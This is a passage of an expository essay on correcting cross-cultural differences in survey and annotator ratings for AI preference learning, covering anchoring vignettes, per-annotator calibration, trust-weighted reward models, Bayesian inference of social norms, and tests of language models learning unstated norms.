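Researchers can separate what people are judging from how they judge it by having everyone judge the same thing. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) developed a method for this, called *anchoring vignettes*, in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. They quote Amartya Sen on how badly uncorrected answers can mislead. The Indian state of Kerala has the country's highest life expectancy, but its people report the most illness. People in Bihar, where lives are short and medical care is poor, report the least. Americans report even more illness than Keralans. These reports alone would make Bihar look like the healthiest of the three.

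With anchoring vignettes, respondents answer a question about themselves, then answer it about several fictional people using the same scale. Because all respondents read the same descriptions, differences in how they rate a fictional person should come from how they use the scale.

Suppose a company asks two annotators, Rosa and Karl, to rate from 1 to 10 how satisfied they are with a chatbot's reply. They also rate how satisfied three fictional users would be. Mara asked for a bus time and got the wrong one, Tomas got the right one after a needless lecture, and Lena got exactly what she wanted.

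| Whose satisfaction | Rosa's rating | Karl's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mara | 4 | 2 |
| Tomas | 7 | 4 |
| Lena | 10 | 6 |
| The annotator's own | 6 | 5 |

Rosa's own rating is higher than Karl's, but she places herself below Tomas, while Karl places himself above him. A simple version of the correction sets Mara at 0 and Lena at 1 and works out where each annotator falls between them:

corrected rating = (own rating − rating of Mara) / (rating of Lena − rating of Mara)

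This gives (6 − 4)/(10 − 4), or 0.33, for Rosa and (5 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 0.75, for Karl. Karl is more satisfied than Rosa but uses lower numbers. King and colleagues also describe a method that records only which fictional people each respondent falls between. Their statistical model lets researchers save money by giving the vignettes to only some respondents.

They tested the approach in 2002 with 430 people in two provinces of China and 551 in three Mexican states. They asked how much say people had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, with five possible answers from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The fictional people all lacked clean drinking water but had different chances of doing something about it. For example, Alison was backing an opposition candidate who looked likely to win, while Moses could not vote and suffered in silence.

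In the uncorrected answers, the Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans did, even though Mexico had recently voted out its ruling party in a free election. The correction reversed the order; 40 per cent of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves below Moses. King and colleagues had no independent measure of political influence to check this against, but the corrected order fits much better with what they knew of the two political systems.

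The size of that reversal isn't typical. In *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national (in)comparability of survey measures*, Lin and Lee propose a measure of how much countries differ in their use of a scale. It is the share of variation in ratings of fictional cases that comes from the country rather than the case, after excluding differences between individuals in the same country. The share was 0.90 for the China and Mexico data, but between 0.01 and 0.07 in four earlier studies of other topics, including democracy and interest in politics.

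Lin and Lee also asked about 2,000 people in each of nine European countries to place three fictional parties on a scale from left to right. The country's share was 0.11, and Hungary and Poland differed from the rest. The party descriptions gave specific policies on matters such as redistribution and cultural diversity, so respondents had little room to disagree about what "left" and "right" refer to. The survey therefore shows that Western Europeans use the numbers similarly once they have the same concept in mind. An annotation task that only asks which reply is more "helpful" does not tell annotators what "helpful" refers to.

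### When vignettes fail

The correction depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the fictional people. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands each description the same way, apart from random error. King and colleagues give examples of how each could fail. People who feel inferior to the fictional people might need more influence before they say they have "a lot of say" themselves. Some respondents might think of personal connections when a vignette is meant to be about elections.

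Modesty breaks the first assumption, because a modest person plays down her own case but has no reason to play down a stranger's. Suppose the reply praises a poem Karl wrote. He is as satisfied as before, but out of modesty he rates the reply 3 instead of 5. His ratings of Mara and Lena stay the same, so his corrected rating falls to (3 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 0.25, which is lower than Rosa's. Even after correcting for his low numbers, the company would mistake his modesty for dissatisfaction, and it might trust this result more than the uncorrected one.

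The method suits communities that share a concept but attach different numbers to it. King and colleagues say that it corrects for differences in how people use the answer categories, and that they rely on clear writing to make everyone understand the question the same way. They add that no procedure can produce comparable answers if what researchers want to measure has no consistent meaning across cultures.

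### Putting everyone on the same scale

Writing vignettes takes work, so researchers often use a correction that needs only the existing ratings. They subtract a person's average rating from each of that person's ratings, then divide by the standard deviation of those ratings, a measure of how widely they are spread. Everyone's ratings then have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste—sound correspondences in AI-generated music*, used this on ratings from 361 people in Argentina, Italy and Japan. Participants listened to music that an AI model had generated from the words "sweet", "sour", "bitter" and "salty", and rated each clip from 1 to 5 on twelve descriptions, including the four tastes and emotions such as happiness and fear.

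The Japanese participants gave an average rating of 2.69, compared with 1.98 in Argentina and 1.97 in Italy. They also used the ends of the scale less, choosing 1 or 5 for 26 per cent of their ratings, compared with nearly half in the other two groups. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation that a factor explains once the other factors in the analysis are set aside. For the effect of country on the overall level of ratings, it fell from 0.069 before the correction to below 0.001 after it.

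Spanio and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent difference between the countries came from how people used the scale. The fall in the statistic can't establish this, because the correction makes each participant's ratings average 0, so each country's ratings also average 0 whatever caused the original difference. The Japanese participants may have used higher numbers for the same experience, or the music may really have struck them as more sour, happier and more frightening all at once. The researchers acknowledge that the correction removes differences in level and spread by design. Their figures on the use of 1s and 5s make a difference in scale use plausible, but those figures come from the same ratings.

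Three invented annotators show what the correction can erase. Each rates the same three replies from 1 to 10.

| Annotator | Original ratings | Standardised ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Likes all three replies | 8, 9, 10 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Dislikes all three replies | 1, 2, 3 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Thinks the replies differ greatly | 1, 5, 9 | −1, 0, 1 |

The correction removes irrelevant variation if these annotators only used the scale differently. But if they meant what they said, it hides that one of them disliked everything and that another cared much more about which reply she got. Losing information about how much each person cares is serious for a company that needs a compromise between communities, because it can no longer tell who has more at stake.

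Standardising does preserve the pattern within each person's ratings, and the music study is more informative about that pattern. Participants in the three countries still differed in which descriptions they applied to which clips, and the correction hardly changed the size of these differences. Those in Italy and Japan mostly called rough, dissonant clips sour, while those in Argentina called them bitter. These effects were modest, each explaining less than 3 per cent of the variation. It is also unclear from them whether people heard the clips differently or used the words for "sour" and "bitter" differently.

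The correction doesn't fix the problem with the poets' answers because it preserves their pattern. A poet who, out of modesty, rates the list of faults above the praise still does so after the correction.

### Calibrating each annotator

Standardising treats a person with five ratings like a person with five hundred. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects more cautiously when there is less data. The method starts from one reward function fitted to everyone's choices, then fits a line that converts the reward into each person's own scores:

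score = slope × reward + offset

The slope is how many points a person's score rises when the reward rises by 1, and the offset is the score she gives when the reward is 0. A lenient annotator has a high offset, and someone who uses only the middle of the scale has a small slope.

A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so Raj moves each annotator's slope part of the way towards the average slope. The weight on the annotator's own slope is τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is how much slopes really vary between people and V is the uncertainty in that annotator's estimated slope. Suppose the average slope is 5, τ² is 4 and the line fitted to one annotator's ratings has a slope of 10. If she has supplied many ratings and V is 1, the weight is 0.8 and her adjusted slope is 9. If she has supplied few and V is 12, the weight is 0.25 and her adjusted slope is 6.25. Raj adjusts the offset in the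 same way.

Raj tested this on 1,394 of the roughly 1,500 participants in PRISM, predicting scores that the method had not used for fitting. With one line for everybody, the typical error was 25.5 points out of 100. A separate line for each person reduced it to 23.7, and the cautious version reduced it to 23.3, an improvement of 8.58 per cent over the single line. On PluriHarms, the improvement was 9.66 per cent.

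The correction does not change which answer a person ranks higher, provided her slope is positive, because a rising line preserves order. The model ordered 68.3 per cent of pairs correctly with or without the correction. The correction does improve the estimate of how much higher one answer scores than another, which matters because training responds to the size of the difference.

Raj also checked whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English predicted a person's line. After allowing for the number of tests, only the link between gender and offset remained, and it explained 1.8 per cent of the variation. In PRISM, then, differences in how people used the scale were mostly individual, and a separate correction for each region would have missed nearly all of them.

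After the adjustment towards the average, only one of the 1,394 participants in PRISM had a negative slope, which means scoring answers in the opposite order to the shared reward, and that slope was close to zero. This is mild evidence that wholesale reversal is rare, but each slope covers everything a person rated, so it could easily miss someone who reverses her marks on a single subject. The offset is also ambiguous, since someone with a low offset may be a strict marker or may think the answers are poor.

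### Adding fixed points to comparisons

Comparisons contain even less information than scores. As with distributional preference learning, they can't determine both the average and the spread of a reply's reward. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that two extra labels per reply, which they call anchors, are enough to determine both. One anchor records whether the reply passes a low threshold for quality, and the other records whether it passes a high one.

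Suppose the low threshold is a reward of 0 and the high one a reward of 1, and people's rewards for each reply follow a bell curve. If 84 per cent of people pass a reply at the low threshold and 50 per cent at the high one, its average reward must be 1, because half the people are above that point. Its standard deviation must also be 1, because 84 per cent of a bell curve lies above the point one standard deviation below its average. If 69 per cent pass another reply at the low threshold and 50 per cent at the high one, its average is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2, which means people disagree more about it.

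The method improved on earlier ones on four datasets in which annotators often disagree. But the proof assumes that everyone has the same thresholds. In practice, Fang and colleagues built the labels from the scores of other reward models or AI judges, then set the thresholds so that fixed shares of replies fell above and below them. Labels made this way carry over whatever interpretation of people's choices those systems have learned. Asking annotators for the labels would not be safer where modesty is involved, because a poet who won't mark praise of her work as the better reply may not call it "good" either.

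### Questions that behave differently between groups

Researchers can look for individual questions that work differently across groups, instead of correcting all of a group's answers. A question shows *differential item functioning* if people from different groups tend to answer it differently even when they are alike in what it is meant to measure. The idea comes from educational testing, where it describes a question that one group of students is less likely to get right than equally able students from another group.

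The definition excludes simple differences in averages. If one community likes praise less and says so on every question, the questions are working properly. The test therefore has to compare people at the same underlying level, which it estimates from their answers to all the questions together. A common model is:

P(answer in category k or higher) = σ(a × (θ − bₖ))

Here θ is the person's underlying level, bₖ is the level at which she has an even chance of reaching category k, and a is how sharply the question separates people above that level from people below it. The researcher fits the model once with the same a and b for both groups, then again with separate values for each group on one question. If the second fit is much better, the groups respond to that question differently.

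In *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems*, Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues (2026) analysed a survey about AI agents that chat on behalf of dating app users. Of the 2,617 respondents, 2,385 answered in Russian and 232 in English. Five of the seven questions worked the same way in both languages. The two that did not were about how people would feel if a match's agent replied to them, and about two agents chatting to find common interests before the humans joined in.

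People who answered in English were more likely to choose the most negative option on both questions than people who answered in Russian and were equally receptive to agents overall. For the question about two agents, that option was "strange and frightening". People had an even chance of avoiding it at a receptivity of −1.73 in Russian and −0.94 in English, where 0 is average. If the question distinguishes more receptive people from less receptive people equally well in both languages, someone with a receptivity of −1 would avoid the option with probability 0.92 on the Russian form and 0.45 on the English one.

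In the model that treated the two forms as equivalent, language seemed to make almost no difference to how willing people were to deal with someone else's agent, because the English group's harsher answers cancelled out its greater willingness. Once Leshchikova and colleagues let the two questions differ, the English group came out as somewhat more willing, by 0.20 standard deviations. The same tests showed that nearly all the questions worked alike for men and women, so the researchers treat women's lower receptiveness as a real difference in attitude.

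They hypothesize that accepting messages from an agent involves norms about politeness and authenticity, which vary between cultures, while sending out one's own agent is more of a private calculation. But the English group was small and had chosen the English form, and the translation may have made the negative options sound stronger in one language. The test can identify a question that works differently between groups, but researchers still have to work out why.

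The test also depends on the other questions. The usual procedure checks each question against the rest, which assumes that the rest are sound. King and colleagues point out that this is circular, because each checked question is then used to test the next one. If every question asks poets about praise of their own work, and modesty lowers all of the smaller community's answers by the same amount, no question will stand out. The questions will seem to work properly, and the smaller community will appear to dislike praise.

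The company would do better to include questions about praise of other people's poems, where the poets have no reason to be modest. If modesty is affecting their answers, the answers about their own work should then differ from the rest. But some people may truly enjoy seeing others praised and hate being praised themselves, and their answers would show the same pattern.

### Reversing an annotator's marks

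None of these corrections would turn around the marks of a poet who consistently chooses the reply she likes less. A method called TriTrust does exactly that. In Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, every annotator has a trust value α, which may be negative, and the method learns it together with one reward function R for everybody:

P(annotator marks A above B) = σ(α × (R(A) − R(B)))

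The trust value plays the same role as the rationality parameter β in the Boltzmann model. If it is near zero, the annotator's marks have little effect. If it is negative, each of her marks counts as support for the answer she rejected.

Reversing the sign of R and of every α leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as with the poets' marks earlier, so the method relies on the majority to choose between the two versions. Training begins with every reward at zero and every annotator equally trusted. In the poem experiment, the reward for praise rises because the larger community's marks, which push it up, outnumber the smaller community's marks, which push it down. The smaller community's marks then conflict with the learned reward, so the method lowers its members' trust values until they become negative.

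Hosseini and colleagues report that the method found the right direction in about 99 per cent of their synthetic tests in which reliable annotators were in the majority. On four simulated control tasks, it also trained better behaviour than three existing methods when some annotators were adversarial, meaning they consistently favoured the wrong behaviour. Discarding these annotators' answers would waste information, since someone who is reliably wrong is as informative as someone who is reliably right.

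That reasoning holds when there is a right answer. A control task has an intended reward, and an annotator who always opposes it is mistaken or malicious. A poet who dislikes praise is not mistaken or malicious, but her marks look the same as that annotator's. For members of the smaller community, the table compares the true reward gap between praise and the list of faults in each case with the gap each method would assign.

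| | If they like praise but are modest | If they dislike praise |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | +1.39 | −1.39 |
| One pooled reward | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| A separate reward for the community | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Shared reward with signed trust | +1.39 | +1.39 |

Signed trust gives exactly the right answer about the modest poets, which neither pooling nor a separate reward can do. But if the poets really dislike praise, it gets the answer backwards, treating their objections as evidence in favour of praise, and the more consistently they object, the stronger that evidence becomes. Pooling would at least have let their marks lower the reward. The company might not notice the mistake, because the model would predict everyone's marks very well and the shared reward would appear to have unanimous support.

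The method can also fail because it requires a reliable majority. If modest people supplied 60 per cent of the marks, the reward for praise would fall at the start of training. The method would then treat the modest majority's marks as reliable and reverse those of the people who had said plainly that they liked praise. The resulting reward would imply that everyone preferred to read about their faults, although nobody did. People who share a convention may agree with one another, but their agreement doesn't make the literal reading of their marks correct.

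Real conventions also tend to cover only some subjects, while the method gives each annotator a single trust value. Suppose a fifth of a poet's comparisons involve her own work, and she reverses her answers only on those. If every reward gap is 1.39, she agrees with the true reward 68 per cent of the time and gets a trust value of about 0.54. The method would give all her answers somewhat less weight and still read the modest ones literally. A separate trust value for each subject could account for her modesty, but it would also let the method reverse any opinion on which she sincerely differs from most people.

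So before using a negative weight, the company needs evidence about these annotators that doesn't come from their marks, such as which replies they save privately.

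## Can a system separate what people want from what their community expects of them?

A signed trust value reverses a modest annotator's marks, as if her modesty were a personal quirk. Another approach is to model the community's convention as a second cause of what people do, alongside their desires. Tan and Ong (2019) built such a model in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* to describe how ordinary people explain one another's behaviour.

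In the litter example, Avery is walking along a city street with some crumpled paper. Whether Avery drops it depends on whether Avery wants to and whether there is a norm against littering. A passer-by, Darcy, sees Avery drop the paper and can either ask Avery to pick it up or say nothing. Darcy's response depends on whether Darcy wants the paper off the ground and on the same norm. An observer who sees only their actions has to infer what each of them wants and whether the norm exists.

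The model's key idea is that desires are individual, while a norm applies to everyone in the setting. Avery's behaviour reveals little about Darcy's tastes, but both people's behaviour is evidence about the norm. An observer can therefore learn a norm by watching many people, but has to learn each person's desires separately.

### Three strangers and their trays

Tan and Ong also describe a traveller in a foreign cafeteria who sees someone carry a tray to the far end of the room to return it. That person might like returning trays, or people there might expect it. A calculation with invented numbers shows how watching more people shifts the traveller's belief from the first explanation to the second.

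Suppose the traveller initially thinks that there is a 20 per cent chance of a norm and that one person in ten likes returning trays. If there is a norm, everyone returns a tray with probability 0.9. If there isn't, the probability is still 0.9 for people who like returning trays, but 0.05 for the rest. Without a norm, a stranger returns her tray with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135. Each returned tray is therefore 0.9/0.135, or about 6.7, times as likely if the norm exists.

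| Strangers seen returning a tray | Probability of a norm | Probability that the first stranger likes returning trays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| One | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Two | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| Three | 0.99 | 0.11 |

After one tray, the traveller thinks a personal liking and a norm are both more likely than before. After three, the traveller is nearly sure of the norm. The estimate of the first stranger's liking has fallen almost back to where it began, even though she has done nothing more, because the norm now accounts for her behaviour.

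The traveller can now predict that in a cafeteria where nobody expects people to return trays, she would return hers with probability 0.14. A learner that considered only desires would conclude from her single act that she probably likes returning trays (0.67), and would expect her to return one in the second cafeteria with probability 0.62. If it watched her return her tray every day for a week, it would become almost certain that she likes doing so, and its prediction for the second cafeteria would be even less accurate.

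In the onion-sharing game, a learner that had inferred a norm about answering requests could predict that players who gave only out of courtesy would stop giving when nobody asked.

### Do people reason this way?

Tan and Ong tested the model on 200 Americans, using the litter scene and a similar one in which Bailey leaves a tray on the table and Casey notices. Some participants judged how likely each act would be with or without the norm and the desire, and the researchers used their answers to set the model's probabilities. Others judged how likely the norm and the desires were after hearing what the characters did. The table shows how closely different versions of the model correlated with this second group's judgements, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

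| Version of the model | Trays | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Norms change desires, and both affect acts | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms and desires affect acts independently | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect acts only by changing desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The litter results favour the full version in the first row. For trays, a model with no norm did as well as the full version, and two simpler versions did better. Tan and Ong suggest that a prohibition tends to conflict with what people want, which makes the norm's separate influence easier to detect. Participants also gave more direct evidence, saying that a norm would make people more likely to comply whether or not they wanted to, and that it would change what people wanted.

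Participants also combined evidence from the two characters. They thought a norm less likely when Avery dropped the paper and more likely again when Darcy objected. But each scene had only one person acting and one reacting, so the experiment did not test whether people learn a norm from a series of strangers, as in the tray calculation. Before anyone in the story acted, many participants were already sure that the norms existed.

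Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, ran a larger test of a related idea, with 1,554 Americans in six experiments. In one story, two people at a food truck could walk away, fetch a knife and divide a burrito, or take bites from the same burrito. The model treats them as choosing together, and scores each option by what they gain from it minus two costs:

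score = desire × how far the option satisfies it − effort − risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

The last term is the awkwardness of the act. Risk measures how much the act exposes the two people to each other, and intimacy runs from 0 for a very formal relationship to 1 for a very close one. γ sets how quickly closeness removes the awkwardness. The full model also gives each of the three terms a weight. A language model suggested what else the pair could have done and rated each option. The researchers then used the Boltzmann formula to work backwards from the choice.

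Participants inferred a stronger desire for the burrito when a formal pair shared it than when a close pair did, because the formal pair had put up with more awkwardness to get it. They took a refusal to share as better evidence of not wanting the burrito when it came from a close pair than from a formal one. The model's predictions correlated with participants' average judgements at about 0.99, and a version of the model that left out awkwardness could not reproduce the effect of the relationship. The fit is this close partly because the researchers adjusted the model after examining the original version's errors.

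Communities could also differ in what they find awkward. Chen and colleagues point out that in some places, people in fairly formal relationships eat from a common dish or tell each other their salaries. A model that uses American awkwardness ratings might infer that two colleagues there who share a bowl are very hungry or very close. The researchers suggest that closeness may reduce awkwardness everywhere, while communities differ in which acts are awkward to begin with. If so, a developer could keep the formula and replace the ratings. But the researchers tested only Americans, and they instructed the language model to answer as an ordinary American adult.

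Both studies measured whether a model agreed with human observers. The characters were fictional, so there were no real desires to check the observers' guesses against. A model that matched American observers perfectly would also share any mistakes they make about people elsewhere.

### Learning the rules of an orchard

People in real communities follow many norms at once, some of which apply only at certain times or to certain people. Oldenburg and Tan (2024) studied this in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems* using a Markov game, in which several agents act at each step, their combined actions change the state of the world, and each receives its own reward. In their version, simulated agents gather apples, which regrow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Agents have their own territories, and some have roles such as cleaner or farmer.

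A norm here is a rule that classifies an agent's behaviour as compliant or not. It can be a prohibition, such as a ban on taking apples from someone else's territory, or an obligation, such as requiring cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once more than 30 per cent of it is dirty. Agents plan how to get apples with the least effort, counting a penalty against any plan that breaks a prohibition they believe in. When an obligation comes due, they stop gathering apples until they have met it.

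A newcomer starts with a list of 68 candidate rules. For each rule, it predicts what the other agents would do if they followed it while pursuing their own interests. It then raises or lowers the rule's probability according to how well the prediction matches what they did. For example, if an agent walks around ripe apples on a neighbour's land, a rule against taking them becomes more likely. The newcomer takes the other agents' desires as given, so this method can be used to learn norms but not yet to learn norms and desires together.

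The newcomer also updates each rule separately, as if it were the only one. Otherwise it would have to compare about 300 billion billion combinations of the 68 rules.

Oldenburg and Tan placed the newcomer among three experienced agents who followed five rules. After 300 steps, it had learned 83 per cent of the rules on average, whereas methods that learn by trial and error had needed millions of steps. But only 32 per cent of the rules it had accepted were real. In some runs it decided that nobody was allowed to move when more than 55 per cent of the river was dirty. The cleaner never let the river get that dirty, so the newcomer had never seen anyone break this false rule. Other false rules were near-copies of real ones. The newcomer updated its belief in each rule separately, so behaviour that a real rule already explained also counted as evidence for its near-copies.

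The newcomer made the opposite mistake about the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. Paying was difficult because the farmer had to run after the cleaner, and the newcomer often concluded that no such duty existed. Its final average confidence in this rule was only 0.4.

In further simulations, old agents died and novices replaced them. Prohibitions survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Obligations died out even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because novices could learn a role's duties only from the one or two agents who had that role. Oldenburg and Tan then started a group of three agents with no established norms. Each tried out rules it thought might exist, and the others took this behaviour as evidence that the rules existed. The group came to share a set of rules, many of them useless.

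A system that finds too many norms will also misjudge what people want. If it wrongly believes that a norm forbids praise, it will discount people's sincere objections to praise as mere compliance. Based on these simulations, that error looks likely when a learner expects norms and has a long list to choose from. The simulations favoured the learner in other ways, because the researchers designed the agents to care about following norms and included the real rules on the list.

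### Shared norms and shared tastes

The probability of a norm rises so quickly in the tray calculation because the calculation assumes that people's tastes are independent. Suppose the traveller also considers that everyone in this town may like returning trays. Three returned trays are equally probable under this shared taste and under the norm, so seeing them does not change the relative probability of the two explanations, and neither would seeing more.

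The same is true of the poets in the smaller community. If the company assumes their tastes are independent, it will take their similar marks as evidence of a norm of modesty, even if they all grew up disliking praise.

People's reactions to a breach are more informative than the behaviour itself. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), a workshop collection, summarises a distinction by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. People follow a descriptive norm, such as a fashion, because they expect others to do the same, and a social norm because they also believe that others think they ought to. People who merely share a taste for tea have no reason to scold someone for drinking water. Darcy's objection to the litter therefore provides evidence of a social norm that clean pavements alone would not.

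But Darcy might simply be fussy. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, found that observers judge the act and the punisher together. They invented societies in which, for example, an authority catches someone "daxing" and takes away all, half or none of that person's "jats". Participants generally thought an act was more wrong if the authority punished it, but the effect was much weaker if they had heard that the authority didn't particularly care about justice.

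In their last experiment, Radkani and colleagues told one group that daxing was harmful and another that it was harmless, then showed both groups the same four harsh punishments. Afterwards, the groups' ratings of how wrong daxing was still differed by 2 points on a seven-point scale. Their ratings of how much the authority cared about justice, which had not differed before, now differed by 1.7 points. A learner that starts with its own community's norms could likewise interpret a local reprimand as prejudice and learn nothing about the norm behind it.

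The learner also has to know who shares the norm. Suppose the traveller sees three locals return their trays and then two tourists leave theirs. If the traveller mistakes the tourists for locals, the estimated probability of a norm falls from 0.99 to 0.50, even though every local complied. Locals may also differ in what they think the norm is. In the economic model of *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure* (2026), people can perceive the norm differently, and each person weighs material gain against the discomfort of departing from the norm as she perceives it.

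Finally, people may come to want what the norm requires. Suppose that growing up with the norm has made half the locals like returning trays, instead of a tenth. After seeing the three trays returned, the traveller is as sure of the norm as before, but the probability that the first stranger likes returning trays is now 0.50. The probability that she would return one where nobody expects it rises from 0.14 to 0.48. The traveller has seen the same behaviour in both cases, so the prediction depends on an assumption about how much the norm shapes what people want.

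### Language models as newcomers

A list of 68 rules is enough for an orchard, but nobody could list every norm a real community might have. Language models can state their own guesses about a community's norms, and two studies from 2026 tested how well they do this.

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed language models in simulated cafés, shops and other settings with an unstated rule. The 50 rules were arbitrary, such as an odd shape for a queue, so that models could not rely on customs they already knew. A model had 200 steps to pursue its own goals and watch others, and a red cross appeared on anyone who broke the rule. The researchers then tested the model in new situations and counted a success only if it completed its task without breaking the rule.

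Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, succeeded 55.3 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 44.0 per cent. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its score rose to 90.7 per cent, so most of the difficulty was in learning the rule. People scored 88 per cent, but this figure counts only the best performance on each rule, and an average of four people attempted each one.

The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing when others complied. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It observed 173 moves that broke this rule without penalty, but revised the rule only after receiving a penalty itself. In the tray calculation, seeing one person leave a tray lowers the odds that a norm exists by a factor of nearly nine. The models therefore made little use of the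 kind of evidence that Tan and Ong's approach relies on most.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can distinguish a norm from personal habits. A newcomer joined a discussion in which the other two participants shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden rule of style, such as including a particular symbol. These participants also had habits that nobody enforced. Models that tried to work out the rule often copied these habits as well. In one case, the rule required a single symbol, but a model concluded that it also had to use a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish".

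Wynn and colleagues then limited replies to 200 words and gave the others wordy habits, such as beginning each answer with a sonnet. Both accuracy and compliance fell steeply for nearly all the models, although a newcomer that recognised the habits as optional could have dropped them. Earlier research had found that young children, by contrast, copy pointless actions less when copying has a downside.

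When one of only two other participants had a habit, half the community had it, which made norms and habits harder to tell apart. Li and colleagues got better results when they gave all the other agents an unenforced habit. GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook this habit for the norm, but they tested this only on the eight rules it had already mastered.

Neither study asked models to infer what the others wanted, so they test only half of the problem. Models that miss a norm are likely to attribute the behavior it causes to people's desires.

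### Serving the norm or the desire

Suppose a system managed to separate what people want from what their community expects of them, and concluded that a poet would enjoy praise but follows a norm of modesty. It would still have to decide whether to give her praise or a list of faults.

The case for serving her desire is that the norm governs what she says about her work, not what she may read. If she reads the praise in private, she breaks no rule and nobody else loses anything. A norm can also survive without doing anyone much good, as the useless rules in the orchard did. If people follow a norm mainly because they overestimate how many others support it, an assistant that always complies will help keep it going. An assistant might even enforce norms that nobody has, since Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer accepted so many false rules.

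One reason to honour a norm is that it can protect other people. An assistant is not obliged to help someone who would like to drop litter, because others would have to live with the mess. Honouring a norm can also be in the person's own interest. An assistant that put the last apple on a polite guest's plate would embarrass her in front of the other guests, and her wish to avoid that is as real as her wish for the apple.

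The better a norm explains an act, the less the act reveals about what the person wants. After three trays, the traveller was 99 per cent sure of the norm, but the estimate of the first stranger's liking had risen only from an initial guess of 0.10 to 0.11. A system that overrides a norm to serve the desire behind it may therefore be acting mostly on its designers' assumptions about what people like.

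*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects individual preferences as the target for a general assistant. It argues that annotators in RLHF mostly judge whether an answer meets a standard such as harmlessness, rather than report what they would want as users, and that developers should therefore aim for the standards that suit an assistant's role. This account fits many annotation tasks well, but communities may disagree about what a good assistant would say about someone's poem.

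An assistant can often follow a community's norm and still give the person what she wants. It can offer tea again after a polite refusal, or show the poet her praise in private while keeping it out of a public review. To do this, it must know where the norm applies, which separating norms from desires is meant to reveal. When the assistant can satisfy both, doing so seems clearly better than choosing one over the other.

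The choice is harder when the norm restricts the outcome itself and disadvantages the person who follows it. Suppose custom requires the newest member of a household to eat last, and she says she prefers it that way. She may be hiding a wish to eat with the others, or she may have come to prefer eating last. An assistant that arranged an earlier meal for her would be helping her in the first case and overruling her in the second, but she would behave the same way at the table in both.

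## Should a system ask for reasons instead of inferring them?

If an assistant can't tell from watching the table whether the newest member of the household wants to eat last, it could ask her, and ask why. The company could also ask its poets for their reasons. A few hundred explanations might show whether the smaller community dislikes praise or is being modest, which another million marks won't.

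Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, collected explanations of this kind in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. For their dataset, Re3Culture, more than 700 people (the tables list 924) filled in questionnaires about their general values. About 500 of them, judging by the averages in the tables, then gave a total of 6,402 answers to questions about particular situations.

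Each participant picked a topic, such as family or work, and wrote a few principles for how people in her culture should behave in that area. She then chose a question she considered realistic, important to her culture, and likely to get a different answer elsewhere. She selected the values that mattered to the question from a list of up to a dozen, added any that were missing, and ranked them. She then wrote an answer guided by the ranking and described replies that would be out of place. She did this twice, once for what her community expects and once for what she thinks herself.

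One participant from Singapore considered whether a person should keep in the background and not seek the spotlight. Showing modesty and restraint in public came first in the ranking for the community, but the participant's personal ranking began with rewarding competence and achievement and did not include modesty. If a poet filled in such a form honestly, the company would learn whether she was being modest.

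### What a preference leaves out

Yao and colleagues used PRISM to test whether people's preferences between chatbot answers show which values they hold. For conversations about values or controversial subjects, they used an AI classifier to sort the reasons people had written for preferring one answer. Helpfulness came up in 55.7 per cent of explanations, factual accuracy in 29.5 per cent, fluency in 17.4 per cent, and agreement with the person's values in only 11.4 per cent. (An explanation could contain several reasons.) People did not mention values steadily more often as the difference between the values expressed in the two answers increased. The share was 5.7 per cent for the quarter of pairs that differed least, 15.5 and 13.9 per cent for the middle quarters, and 10.4 per cent for the quarter that differed most.

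These figures count only the reasons that people mentioned. A woman who calls an answer helpful because it takes her duty to her parents seriously is judging by her values, but the classifier might label her reason as helpfulness. The test also assumes that people's explanations reliably show why they chose, which a sceptic about asking for reasons would doubt. Still, the reasons people gave offer little support to a developer who interprets such preferences as expressions of their values.

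People's written answers may not reveal their values either. Yao and colleagues looked for pairs of participants who had reached nearly the same conclusion from different values. In one pair, both participants wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the one from Singapore cared most about accurate, verifiable information and the one from China about public safety and social order. If a true report might cause a panic, the first participant's values would favour publishing it, while the second's might not. A system that had recorded only their shared conclusion would expect them to agree. Yao and colleagues kept only pairs like this one, so their search can't show how common such pairs are.

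### Values in general and values in a situation

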